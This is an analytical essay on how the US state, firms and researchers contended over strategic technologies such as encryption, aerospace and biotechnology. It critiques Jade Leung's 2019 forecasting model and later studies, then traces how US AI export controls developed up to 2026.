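The NSA could do little about researchers, who had no product to license and had the press on their side. It had more influence over companies, which sold products, needed export licences and followed official standards. For most of the 1990s a determined person could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their computer, which was often weak. A state that cannot stop a software technology from spreading may therefore still shape what most people use for years, and leave them less secure.

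Vermeer advises caution about applying the approach used to govern encryption to AI that is easy to obtain and very risky. That seems right, because the American government eventually decided that wide access to encryption was better for the country, and it might never decide the same about a dangerous AI system. AI is also only partly like encryption. Anyone can copy a model once its files are public, which limits what export controls on models can achieve, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count.

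The success of voluntary review is the part of this history that applies least well to AI. Wallerstein attributed it to a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and to a government agency that understood the work. AI has many thousands of researchers, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a government could review those companies' results before release much more easily than the whole field's.

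## The 2019 comparison by Jade Leung and its predictions for AI

Leung argues that governments, firms and researchers competed over satellites, gene-splicing and ciphers in much the same way, though the technologies themselves have little in common. Her central claim is that a strategic general purpose technology "follows a distinct pattern of politics". If she is right, someone who knows how far AI has developed can predict roughly what will happen next. She was head of research and partnerships at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Jade Leung*.

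### The model

Leung describes the state, firms and researchers by their goals, resources and constraints. Their goals stay the same throughout, but their power to achieve them changes. She traces that power through four factors, each of which can help one actor and limit another.

| Factor | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource that shrinks | Resource that grows | Constant constraint |
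| Innovation capacity (the ability to push the technology forward) | Resource that shrinks | Resource that grows | Resource that shrinks |
| Legislative environment (laws and softer rules) | Resource that grows | Constraint that tightens | Constraint that tightens |
| Public concern | Constraint that tightens | Constraint that tightens | Constant resource |

Funding always constrains researchers because they depend on others for money, and the constraints change as companies replace the state as the main funder. Government grants come with rules about how to spend them, while companies tend to limit basic research and open publication. Public concern constrains the state through voters and firms through customers and employees, and researchers can use that concern to gain influence.

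These changes happen in three phases. In the first, *emergence and promise*, discoveries open up a field whose uses nobody can yet foresee. The state pays for most of the research because it tolerates more risk than private investors do.

*Commercialisation and proliferation* begins once people see that the technology can make money. The signs are the first private companies, more patents and more private investment. Companies start selling abroad, and armed forces become interested. Other countries catch up, so the leading country starts to worry about its rivals.

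In the *consolidation and contestation* phase, a few firms come to dominate and their conflicts with the state get worse. Mergers increase and fewer new companies appear. The phase typically starts with a sudden event, such as an accident or an attack, that frightens the public and gives the government enough support to pass new rules.

The state therefore loses influence as a funder and inventor but gains it as a lawmaker, partly because a mature industry has specific products and companies that laws can target. Leung's forecast of tighter control over AI follows from this step.

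She also derives how each pair of actors will get along. Two actors have a *synergy* when their goals align and one has something the other lacks, and a *conflict* when their goals clash and at least one can obstruct the other. For example, firms want to sell to the whole world, but the state wants to keep the technology from its rivals and can pass laws to stop the sales. This conflict should intensify as the technology matures, because the state becomes more willing to use this power.

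### How seven candidates became three cases

Leung looked for technologies that met her definition, had developed in a leading technological power, and had completed the whole life cycle. She took all her cases from the United States because it led many important industries for much of the twentieth century. She then rated seven technologies on economic value, security relevance and generality, and chose the three that ranked "highest in aggregate".

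The ratings in this table are Leung's. The scores were added for illustration, with high as 3, moderate as 2 and low as 1.

| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | Generality | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | High | High | High | 9 |
| Cryptography | High | High | High | 9 |
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate | 8 |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low | 7 |
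| Microprocessors | High | Low | High | 7 |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate | 5 |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High | Between 5 and 9 |

Aerospace qualified as a strategic general purpose technology by one point. If Leung had rated the generality of nuclear technology as moderate, it would have tied with aerospace at 8. Microprocessors would also have scored 8 with a moderate rating for security, and 9 with a high one. Adding up the scores may misread her definition, since a strategic general purpose technology needs all three properties and one low rating could be enough to exclude it. But the result is just as fragile on that reading, because nuclear technology and microprocessors each have only one low rating.

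Leung sets no thresholds between high, moderate and low, so it is hard to say whether the two decisive ratings are correct. The low generality rating for nuclear technology is defensible, but the low security rating for microprocessors is less so. She reports that in November 2018 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on emerging technologies important to national security, and its candidates under AI included specialised chips.

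These two ratings affect the forecast. Nuclear technology would have added a case of state ownership, and microprocessors would have added a technology that is hard to make and is a physical product, which is easier to control than mathematics or software.

Leung required each technology to have gone through the whole life cycle, including a mature commercial industry, which excluded any technology that the state had kept to itself. One of the model's main claims is that funding and expertise move from the state to firms. The selection rule makes that finding much more likely, whatever usually happens to strategic technologies.

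### How well the cases fitted

Leung judged that the model described the three histories well. A simplified version of her comparison of the relationships between the actors appears below. "Yes" means that the relationship developed as she expected.

| Relationship | Expected change | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends on firms' technology | Stronger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
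| The state stops firms spreading the technology | Stronger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face a public backlash for selling to the state | Stronger | No | No | Yes |
| The state supports research | Weaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state stops researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | No | Yes | No |

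The cases fit the model in 16 of the 21 entries. Leung's separate summary of each actor's goals, resources and constraints has 51 entries, and 37 fit. Six of those 37 show only that firms kept pursuing profit and researchers kept wanting to do research, which the model already assumes.

The best-supported claim is that private money replaced public money. This happened in aerospace as the Cold War ended, and in biotechnology after a 1980 ruling allowed patents on living things. The change is less clear in cryptography, perhaps because early research was cheap.

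The evidence that expertise moved from researchers to firms is more mixed. Biotechnology fits well, since start-ups and the large companies that bought them overtook the university laboratories behind the first discoveries. For cryptography, Leung describes a shift from the mathematics of Diffie and Hellman at Stanford to product development at IBM. That order is wrong, because IBM had designed the cipher behind the 1977 federal standard before Diffie and Hellman published their breakthrough in 1976. Companies did later turn public-key cryptography into products.

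Two of the entries are also hard to reconcile with Leung's own text. She writes that legislation increased in all three industries, and cites the satellite export rules for aerospace. Yet in her summary she marks the legislative environment for aerospace as unchanged, because aviation law already regulated the industry. In cryptography, she marks the state's efforts to stop researchers from spreading knowledge as intensifying, but writes that by the 1980s the NSA had turned most of its attention to companies' products and left researchers "largely unmonitored". This conflict would be better described as having faded. The entry matters because she later predicts tighter legal limits on AI researchers.

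Public concern was the weakest part of the model. It matched expectations in only four of nine entries, and Leung calls the evidence inconclusive. Cryptography was the only case in which firms faced a backlash for helping the state, after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and during Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. Researchers clashed with firms over ethics only in biotechnology, where they argued about patents and whether companies should be able to own the results of large projects such as the Human Genome Project.

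### Three corrections to the model

Leung proposed three additions to explain why some cases did not fit. One is whether a technology began as defence-first or civilian-first. In her account, aerospace and cryptography were defence-first, so the state cared about military strength and security from the start. Biotechnology was civilian-first, and the state initially treated it as a source of economic growth. Biosecurity became a central concern much later.

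Leung suggests the state may try harder to stop the spread of defence-first technologies, and may be less willing to restrict firms and researchers when a technology is civilian-first. She says the cases do not provide enough evidence to test either idea.

The model also needs correcting for the state's importance as a customer. Aerospace fits the model worst, which Leung attributes largely to the industry's dependence on government contracts. Biotechnology and cryptography firms, by contrast, earned only a small part of their revenue from the state. A government that buys much of what an industry makes can use the industry's expertise without having its own, and can pass laws the industry opposes, as Congress did with satellite exports.

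Finally, she corrects the original model for treating firms as a single actor that the public could pressure. Consumer companies such as Apple and Google resisted publicly, while less visible telecommunications and infrastructure companies cooperated with the NSA. Aerospace companies faced no backlash because people expected them to work for the government.

The corrections are plausible, but the three cases cannot test them. Only biotechnology was civilian-first, so anything else unique to biotechnology could explain the same differences. The same problem applies to aerospace, the only one of the three that depended on the state as a customer. Leung says the corrections systematically explain the mismatches, but she gives other reasons for five of the 19. She suggests, for example, that cryptographers faced few legal constraints because they were so few in number. A better test would apply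 the corrections to other technologies, or to the same technologies in another country.

### Where AI stood in 2019

Leung dates the emergence of AI from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, to 2012. DARPA remained the main funder of American AI research until the 1990s, but this phase went less smoothly than the model implies. In the model, public funding becomes less important because private investors arrive, whereas governments cut AI funding in the 1970s and again around 1990 because results had fallen short of what researchers had promised.

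Private investment began to grow in the 1980s. Annual sales of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a specialised subject, rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988. In 1983 DARPA launched a programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, and about 60% of the money went to industry.

Leung places AI in the commercial phase from 2013. The number of active AI start-ups more than doubled between January 2015 and January 2018, which fits that phase because she expects fewer new companies once an industry consolidates. But she also reports that seven companies had AI capabilities far beyond those of any other institution. A few dominant firms are a sign of the next phase, so AI seems to have had features of both. This makes it harder to use the model to predict when the most serious conflicts with the state will happen, because they belong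 to the later phase.

Leung classes AI as civilian-first because it began in universities and the government's military interest became central only after 2014, when the Pentagon adopted a strategy that relied on autonomous technology. That classification is debatable, since she also writes that the early booms in AI would probably not have happened without state money, much of it from the Pentagon. She classes cryptography as defence-first even though academics developed its modern form independently of the NSA. As with aircraft, the label seems to depend a good deal on the starting date chosen.

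The classification could weaken her main prediction. If governments are slower to restrict civilian-first technologies, as she suggests, AI companies should expect less control than satellite makers faced. Her summary of how the state's goals changed is the same for AI and biotechnology. In both, economic growth stayed constant as a goal while military strength and safety became more important. On that evidence, biotechnology is the closest comparison, and Congress took decades to impose strong security rules on private biotechnology companies. She could reply that the rivalry with China had already made AI a security issue, which is her reason for expecting tighter control.

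### Export controls

Leung predicted that the US government would increasingly use export controls and similar tools to keep AI technology, knowledge and talent from the country's adversaries. The government's tightening of export rules in all three cases supports this prediction, as does its view by 2019 that China was a threat in AI. Leung was arguing against a common view at the time that AI companies were too big to regulate.

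Leung thought export controls would have a limited effect on AI software, just as they had failed to stop encryption from spreading. The earlier controls had also been expensive for firms and unpopular with scientists, so she expected both groups to object to new ones. The government would have to weigh the security benefit against these drawbacks.

This prediction is specific about the tool, but it was also her safest, since the Commerce Department had already announced plans in November 2018 to write such rules. Her forecast of how effective the rules would be covers only software, so it doesn't address whether controls on computer chips would work better.

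### Firms that work for the military

Leung also predicted that AI companies would divide into those willing to work for the military and security agencies and those that refused on ethical grounds. More than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against the company's involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. After Project Maven, many people expected the whole industry to refuse such work.

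Leung thought that most of the willing firms would be less visible to the public or less sensitive to public opinion. Her examples included the defence contractors BAE Systems and Raytheon, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which had won an $886 million contract for machine learning work. She also pointed to Anduril, a young defence company that had begun working on Maven and might have been taking over the role intended for Google.

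Most of these examples are weak evidence of a divided AI industry, because they involve defence contractors, which already sold to the military and were almost certain to sell it AI too. It was harder to predict whether the companies building the most advanced AI would do the same.

Two of Leung's own examples suggested that some famous firms that sell to consumers would cooperate with the government. In 2018 Amazon employees and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software to the government for immigration enforcement, but Amazon continued. Microsoft employees asked their company to end its work for the immigration agency and withdraw from a Pentagon cloud computing competition. Microsoft condemned the government's policy of separating migrant families but did not change its contracts. Leung's account of which firms would cooperate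 was therefore too narrow even for the evidence she had in 2019.

### The influence of researchers

Leung cited the Amazon and Microsoft disputes as evidence for her prediction that AI researchers would lose political influence. She thought Project Maven might be an exception, along with Google's censored search engine for China, which the company had largely stopped developing after employees objected.

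In Leung's model, researchers matter most while a field depends on basic discoveries. As companies become better at innovating and spend more on research, they gain power over the researchers they fund. She expects the state to add restrictions in the name of national security, such as limits on visas, review of papers before publication, and rules on *deemed exports*, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

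Leung noted that a shortage of qualified people made AI researchers valuable in the short term, and she acknowledged that they had influence over their employers. Her summary of AI nevertheless marks researchers' innovation capacity as falling. This was a forecast, and she thought it might fall as more people trained in the field and companies concentrated on products.

In the model, researchers lose influence because they depend on outside money, which fits university scientists better than company employees. Employees can refuse to work or leave for a competitor, and companies that need them have to take that into account. Employees' influence should therefore decline only if companies can replace them easily or stop caring whether they leave.

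### The exceptions she allowed

Leung called her predictions "conservative by design", because she was extending past trends and did not try to foresee unusual events. She then listed three ways AI might be exceptional. AI companies might become more powerful than any earlier firms, since a single company could accumulate enormous wealth with sufficiently advanced AI. Exceptional tension between the United States and China might lead the state to restrict companies far more and coordinate them much more successfully than she predicted. Researchers might also become an organised political force with a shared mission.

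Listing these exceptions was reasonable, but it makes the predictions harder to test. If the state gained much less control than she predicted, or much more, one exception or another would cover the result. The China exception also overlaps with her main argument, since she expects export controls because of the rivalry. She does not say how much tension would count as exceptional.

### Problems with the study's design

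Leung refined her partly intuitive model on the same three cases she used to judge its accuracy, so it probably fits them better than it would fit other cases. She was open about the method and made corrections to address the remaining mismatches. But she did not make predictions about any historical case before studying it, or set one aside for a final test.

Even three perfect matches would be weak evidence about a fourth case. All three technologies faced export controls. Suppose they were independent draws from a large group of similar technologies, and that every possible rate of export controls in that group was equally likely beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a few observations, then puts the chance of controls on the next technology at (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. There would still be a 5% chance that the true rate was below about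 47%. This calculation is an illustration and not part of the thesis.

The evidence is also weaker because the cases were not independent. All three technologies developed in the same country during the Cold War and the decades after it. Leung starts the last phase of aerospace and biotechnology in 2001, and splits the last phase of cryptography at that year. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed changed American security policy in many fields. Controls may therefore have tightened because of a perceived threat to the country, and not because each technology had matured. A comparison with Britain, France or Japan would have helped separate these explanations.

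Her model also treats the state as one actor, although divisions within the government decided several of the outcomes, including the export rules for satellites. Such a model can predict that conflict with firms will grow, but not who will win when the president, Congress and the agencies disagree.

The model predicts the direction of change but not its size, so it does not distinguish a government that requires a few export licences from one that takes over a company. It also does not predict how long controls will last. In the model, the state's legal power grows as a technology matures, yet the US government relaxed its export rules for encryption in 2000 and for satellites in 2014. Leung acknowledged that encryption firms appeared to have won their fight over export rules, but the model has no later phase in which control loosens.

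Leung identified other gaps in her own model. It leaves out civil society groups and patent disputes, and it does not connect domestic politics with negotiations between countries. She also noted that it presents the pattern as inevitable. Future work could look for moments when governments, firms or researchers might act to avoid damaging conflicts.

The predictions have no dates or probabilities. Words such as "likely" are the only sign of how confident Leung was, and a forecast that something will "increasingly" happen cannot be proved wrong by any particular year. The forecast about export controls is still fairly easy to check, because the rules are public. It is harder to judge whether researchers have become less influential, because she does not say how to measure their influence or which year to use as a baseline.

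Only events after 11 November 2019, the deposit date in Oxford's record, are a fair test of Leung's predictions, because earlier events may have influenced them. She submitted the thesis in July 2019, but she thanked her examiners for helping to refine the predictions, and the final text cites an article from August.

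## Other comparisons from 2020 to 2026 and the objections to them

Leung tried to predict how the government, AI firms and researchers would deal with one another over decades. Other writers, several of them her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, used history to answer narrower questions, such as which legal powers officials would use and which past system of control would suit AI.

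### When an asset deserves the state's attention

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe thought that officials and analysts used the word "strategic" loosely, often to advance agendas of their own. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), they reserve it for assets that warrant attention at the highest levels of the state, and they identify those assets with a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

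Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than the buyer and seller, which a market therefore neglects. Nationalisation here means how far the externality helps one country against its rivals instead of spreading to everyone. It does not refer to taking over firms.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, a score of 0 on any one of them makes an asset non-strategic, however important it is. On a simple scale of 0 or 1, steel is important but scores 0 for externality today, because many countries make it and ordinary trade supplies it well. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, could benefit many people who never paid for it, but it scores 0 for nationalisation because its members, including the United States, China and Russia, share the results.

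Jet engines score 1 on all three. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell a few dozen to the Soviet Union, and Soviet copies later powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought Western pilots over Korea. The sale benefited both buyer and seller but harmed Britain and its allies.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which such externalities arise. With cumulative assets, such as jet engines, the leader's advantages grow until newcomers can hardly catch up. Infrastructure assets, such as railways, bring gains across the economy that their makers cannot charge for. With dependency assets, a country relies on a few foreign suppliers and has no ready substitute.

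These categories help when officials worry about the wrong thing. One of the paper's cases is the US-Japan technology rivalry of the late 1980s, when Americans feared relying on Japanese memory chips. This dependency worry made sense only if Japan could cut off the supply and nobody else could replace it. South Korean firms soon sold memory chips in large quantities, so a Japanese embargo would have lost much of its force within a few years.

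Leung's definition requires that developers be able to capture the economic value, which excludes roads, whereas Ding and Dafoe's formula treats uncaptured value as a reason for the state to step in. Under their formula, a government might have good reason to support AI research that no company can profit from, even though the state and firms would have nothing to fight over.

The formula works better on particular AI assets than on AI as a whole. Advanced chips come from very few factories, so they fit the dependency logic, while the spread of AI skills through ordinary businesses fits the infrastructure logic. As with Leung's ratings, two analysts could easily disagree over a score. The formula also identifies where a government has reason to act, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the government will.

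### Powers the government already had

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) listed ten powers the US government already had by law and ranked them by how likely it was to use them on AI for national security reasons. The paper left out new laws and wartime powers, so a repeat of the 1946 nuclear monopoly was outside its scope.

Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first, because the government was already using all three and would probably do more. The limits on foreign investment are the least familiar. A committee of federal agencies reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and presidents had followed its advice to block several Chinese attempts to buy chipmakers. In 2018 Congress extended these reviews to minority stakes that would give a foreign investor access to critical technology.

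Visas came next. Officials could vet Chinese researchers more strictly or admit more foreign AI workers to strengthen American industry. Secrecy orders ranked sixth. Fischer and colleagues thought the government might already have issued a few for AI, but expected them to matter little because they apply only to patent applications and AI researchers post their results online almost immediately.

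The last four were voluntary review of papers before publication, the Defense Production Act, antitrust enforcement (lawsuits against companies that restrict competition) and a law that would make AI research secret from the moment it is produced, as the 1946 Act did for nuclear data. Fischer and colleagues considered the first two unlikely, and the secrecy law very unlikely, unless security fears rose substantially. The field was too large and too committed to open publication, and many legal experts would consider such a law unconstitutional.

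The ranking has held up unevenly. The Defense Production Act came eighth, and in 2021 Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply it to AI. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety tests. Fischer and colleagues could answer that security fears had risen by then, but such a broad exception makes the ranking hard to prove wrong. One of their reasons for the ranking has also weakened, since the companies that train the leading models now publish much less about their methods.

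### Antitrust as a test of priorities

Antitrust ranked ninth partly because of earlier work by O'Keefe, one of the report's co-authors. For his 2020 paper *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, he looked for every American antitrust case in which historians or lawyers had discussed the influence of national security at length. He summarized eleven, from 1916 to 2015, and recorded for each whether security and economic concerns conflicted, which prevailed, and whether the president took part.

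In 1937 the American company Standard Oil gave the German chemical firm I.G. Farben its process for making a synthetic rubber, but refused to show it to the US Navy. After Pearl Harbor, Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber supply. The Justice Department sued in 1942, and the settlement required the companies Standard owned jointly with I.G. Farben to license their rubber patents for free until the war ended.

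More often, the government protected companies for security reasons. Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 until June 1945 after the armed forces complained that it was disrupting production. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven oil companies for fixing prices and dividing up markets. But Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry, and Washington wanted the same companies to help settle the crisis. Truman reduced the case to a civil one, and the Eisenhower administration gave the companies antitrust immunity to produce Iranian oil together.

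O'Keefe found only one case in which the government used an antitrust suit against a company to advance an unrelated security goal. The government had delayed suing the United Fruit Company to protect the firm's interests in Guatemala, then went ahead in the 1950s to avoid looking too friendly towards it. A government could in principle threaten to break up an AI company unless it worked for the military, but O'Keefe concluded that doing so would go against long practice.

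He also concluded that economic concerns had come to matter more over time. Security and economic concerns conflicted in seven cases. In all four that began before 1974, security generally outweighed economics, but economics outweighed security in two of the three later ones. In the early 1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed breaking up the telephone company AT&T, but President Reagan sided with the Justice Department. In 2015 the Pentagon sought its own power to block defence mergers, but gave up when the antitrust agencies objected.

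Seven cases are too few to show much of a trend. If the date made no difference, there would still be a one in seven chance that both economic wins fell among the last three cases. This calculation is an illustration and not O'Keefe's. He acknowledged that the sample was small and that officials may have left no record of quiet interventions. Missing records would bias his count of threats in particular, since a company that gives in to a private threat never goes to court.

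O'Keefe's last case was still in progress and had two agencies of the US government on opposite sides of a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission had won an order against Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones. The Justice Department sided with the company because weakening it might help China lead in 5G networks, and a court suspended the order, citing those concerns among others. In August 2020, weeks after O'Keefe published, the appeals court threw out the order on competition grounds.

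The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that a court-ordered antitrust remedy against an AI developer might accidentally disrupt oversight that matters for national security.

### Choosing a model to copy

In an August 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer asked which past system of governance would suit AI. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and others wanted the openness of the early internet. Vermeer compared the four technologies on features that affect how easy they are to govern.

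| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets that can be controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "no" under dual use for genetic engineering looks odd because Vermeer is describing policy around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which left deliberate misuse off its agenda.

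He then matched the models to three possible kinds of AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear system might work. If the risks are minimal, governments could fund research and leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as the United States did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the approach to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific institutions helped researchers agree on rules.

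The internet is the most useful addition to the cases in Leung's study, because the government gave up control voluntarily. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation paid for the early networks, and in 1995 the foundation stopped funding its main network and the infrastructure passed into private hands. This later worked against the state when the engineers who set internet standards refused an American request to change them to make lawful wiretaps easier.

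Vermeer concludes from the failed controls on encryption that governments should be wary of two kinds of policy: those that rely mainly on controlling software or *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and those that set national security against economic strength.

His explanation for the failure is less convincing. He says control worked while the NSA, academics and companies agreed on its purpose, and broke down when that consensus faded. But Diffie and Landau judged that the export rules had succeeded for forty years, and for most of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. If growing demand ended the policy, more consultation would only have delayed its end.

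AI also fits awkwardly into his three scenarios because a single system can move between them. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, which suits the nuclear approach. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, others can run the model for far less than it cost to train, so it moves into the cheap and dangerous scenario.

Vermeer and Leung can both be right about the same history because they use it for different purposes. The encryption controls are a bad model, but they are good evidence that the American government will try such controls when it feels threatened. Forecasting requires counting the policies that failed along with those that worked, whereas a policy designer can ignore how typical a policy was if the conditions that made it work are present again.

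### What writers do with the nuclear analogy

More of this work draws on nuclear history than on any other case. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found them by searching academic databases and the web in English and following up references in the works she found. Some cover the early years of the bomb, as Ord's report does, and others cover military strategy or international institutions.

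The remaining group covers domestic safety regulation, which is closest to the question of how a state controls firms. One proposal would require AI developers to show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed, as nuclear operators must. Another would copy nuclear liability law, such as the 1957 act that capped damages to persuade companies to build reactors. A similar cap for AI could subsidize developers as much as restrain them.

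Hatz writes that critics "often" attack proposals modelled on nuclear governance because AI and nuclear technology are so different. She names six examples but does not count how many of the 43 works share the criticism. Such a count would be misleading anyway, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and these probably include some of its strongest opponents.

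She replies to the critics that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into the idea that rival states might sabotage each other's AI projects. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, a plan the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Finally, it makes bold ideas respectable, because presidents and prime ministers once took equally radical proposals seriously.

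This is a good defence of the literature she reviews, but it does not help anyone who wants to forecast. A warning can be useful even if the two technologies have little in common, but a prediction that the US government will take over AI because it took over fission is justified only if AI shares the features of fission that caused the takeover.

### The Manhattan Project mindset

The Manhattan Project comparison meanwhile reached official policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire highly advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy. She thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the many dangers of advanced AI, a need that is hard to reconcile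 with a crash programme.

Gibbons accepts part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and Gibbons sees a parallel in the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. A released model does its damage differently, through the people who later misuse it. But in both cases one person holds enormous responsibility, which makes the public uneasy. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

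Her parallel also raises a difficulty for supporters of a government AI project, which would take the decision away from several company heads and might give it to one president. The wartime project gave the president the decision to use the bomb, and eight decades later the president still makes it alone.

Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that AI and chips resemble oil more than nuclear technology, because private companies dominate the industry, states compete over it and its supply chains are vulnerable. If they are right, O'Keefe's oil case is more relevant than the 1946 Act. In the 1950s, Washington needed the oil companies too much to prosecute them vigorously and relied on them to carry out its foreign policy.

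### How much weight the histories can bear

The most common objection to all this work is that there are too few cases. Ord and others who write about the nuclear precedent raise it themselves, and add that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise. One reply is that a single case can still show how a legal power works. The secrecy orders of 1978, for example, revealed a gap in the law that anyone using it later would face. Another reply is to study smaller decisions, as O'Keefe did, because there are more of them. Neither reply makes it possible to say how often governments take control.

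A related problem is that people remember the dramatic cases. The atomic bomb comes up constantly, while nobody proposes a "laser project" for AI, although Leung considered lasers and left them out. Vermeer's selection has this bias by design. That does little harm when examining proposals people are making, but a forecaster needs the less dramatic cases too. The best remedy would be a list of every technology that officials called strategic at the time and what the government then did about each. Ding and Dafoe's complaint that "strategic" is used loosely suggests that the list would be long and that the government left many of the technologies alone.

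Nearly all the evidence is American. All eleven of O'Keefe's cases arose under American law, and the ten powers listed by Fischer and colleagues also come from American law. Defenders can reply that American practice matters most because many of the leading AI companies are American, which is reasonable when predicting what the US government will do. But the evidence gives no guidance on the Chinese government, and it carries over poorly to countries like France, where the government nationalised aircraft makers that it already dominated as a customer.

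Hindsight also distorts these histories, because a writer who knows the outcome tends to pick out the facts that led to it. Well-informed people at the time were often wrong. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, but only about ten states have ever built the bomb. The best protection is to write forecasts down before the events, which makes the 2021 ranking of powers more useful than its modest claims suggest. Readers can see its mistake about the Defense Production Act because it was published beforehand.

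The objection most specific to AI is that software, unlike uranium, is not a physical material. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and detect its radiation, whereas anyone can copy a file. Several writers in Hatz's review reply that governments should control chips instead of software. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if it focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

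Supporters of chip controls concede that the parallel with uranium is imperfect. Chips are easier to hide because they give off no radiation. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of published model weights, which let people use a finished system without the factories that produced it.

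## How the export-control prediction fared, 2018 to 2026

Leung predicted that the US government would use export controls to keep AI from its adversaries, that the controls would do little to stop software from spreading, and that companies and scientists would object. Three successive administrations have since used export controls, but mainly on computer chips, about which she made no separate forecast. In June 2026 the government also used export law to restrict an American company's two newest models, and American customers lost access to them too.

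### A slow start

Rules that predate the thesis are not evidence for it. The most important is the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018, which required the president to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and the Commerce Department to control their export. That November, the department listed eleven kinds of AI technology as candidates, from neural networks to AI chips. In October 2019 it barred American firms from supplying several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, without a licence, because their technology helped the Chinese government watch Muslims in Xinjiang.

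The 2018 notice led to very little at first. In January 2020 Commerce began to require licences for one narrow kind of software, which trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The Act had widened the department's power over new technologies, but Cremean (2026) argues that economic considerations restrain how it uses that power. At the end of 2021, there were strict rules on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei but hardly any on AI itself.

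### Chips before software

On 26 August 2022 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its two most powerful chips, the A100 and the H100, to China or Russia. A general rule followed on 7 October. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a set computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule covered data exchange because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The rule applied to foreign manufacturers too, since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software.

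Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800. Commerce closed this loophole in October 2023 by replacing the data-link test with one based on computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limit but had fast enough memory to run trained models well. In December 2024 Commerce restricted sales of such memory on its own, which Chinese chipmakers needed for their own designs.

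Chinese companies could buy good chips for about a year before the first correction to the export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. V3 was the base for the reasoning model that caused American technology shares to fall sharply in January 2025.

### The rule on model weights

The government did try to control AI software in the way Leung had expected. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce published a rule that let 18 close allies buy AI chips fairly freely and capped sales to most other countries. It also contained the first American export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, unless the weights were public. Foreigners could still have used a restricted model over the internet, because its weights would have stayed where they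 were.

Companies never had to comply with this rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline for most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

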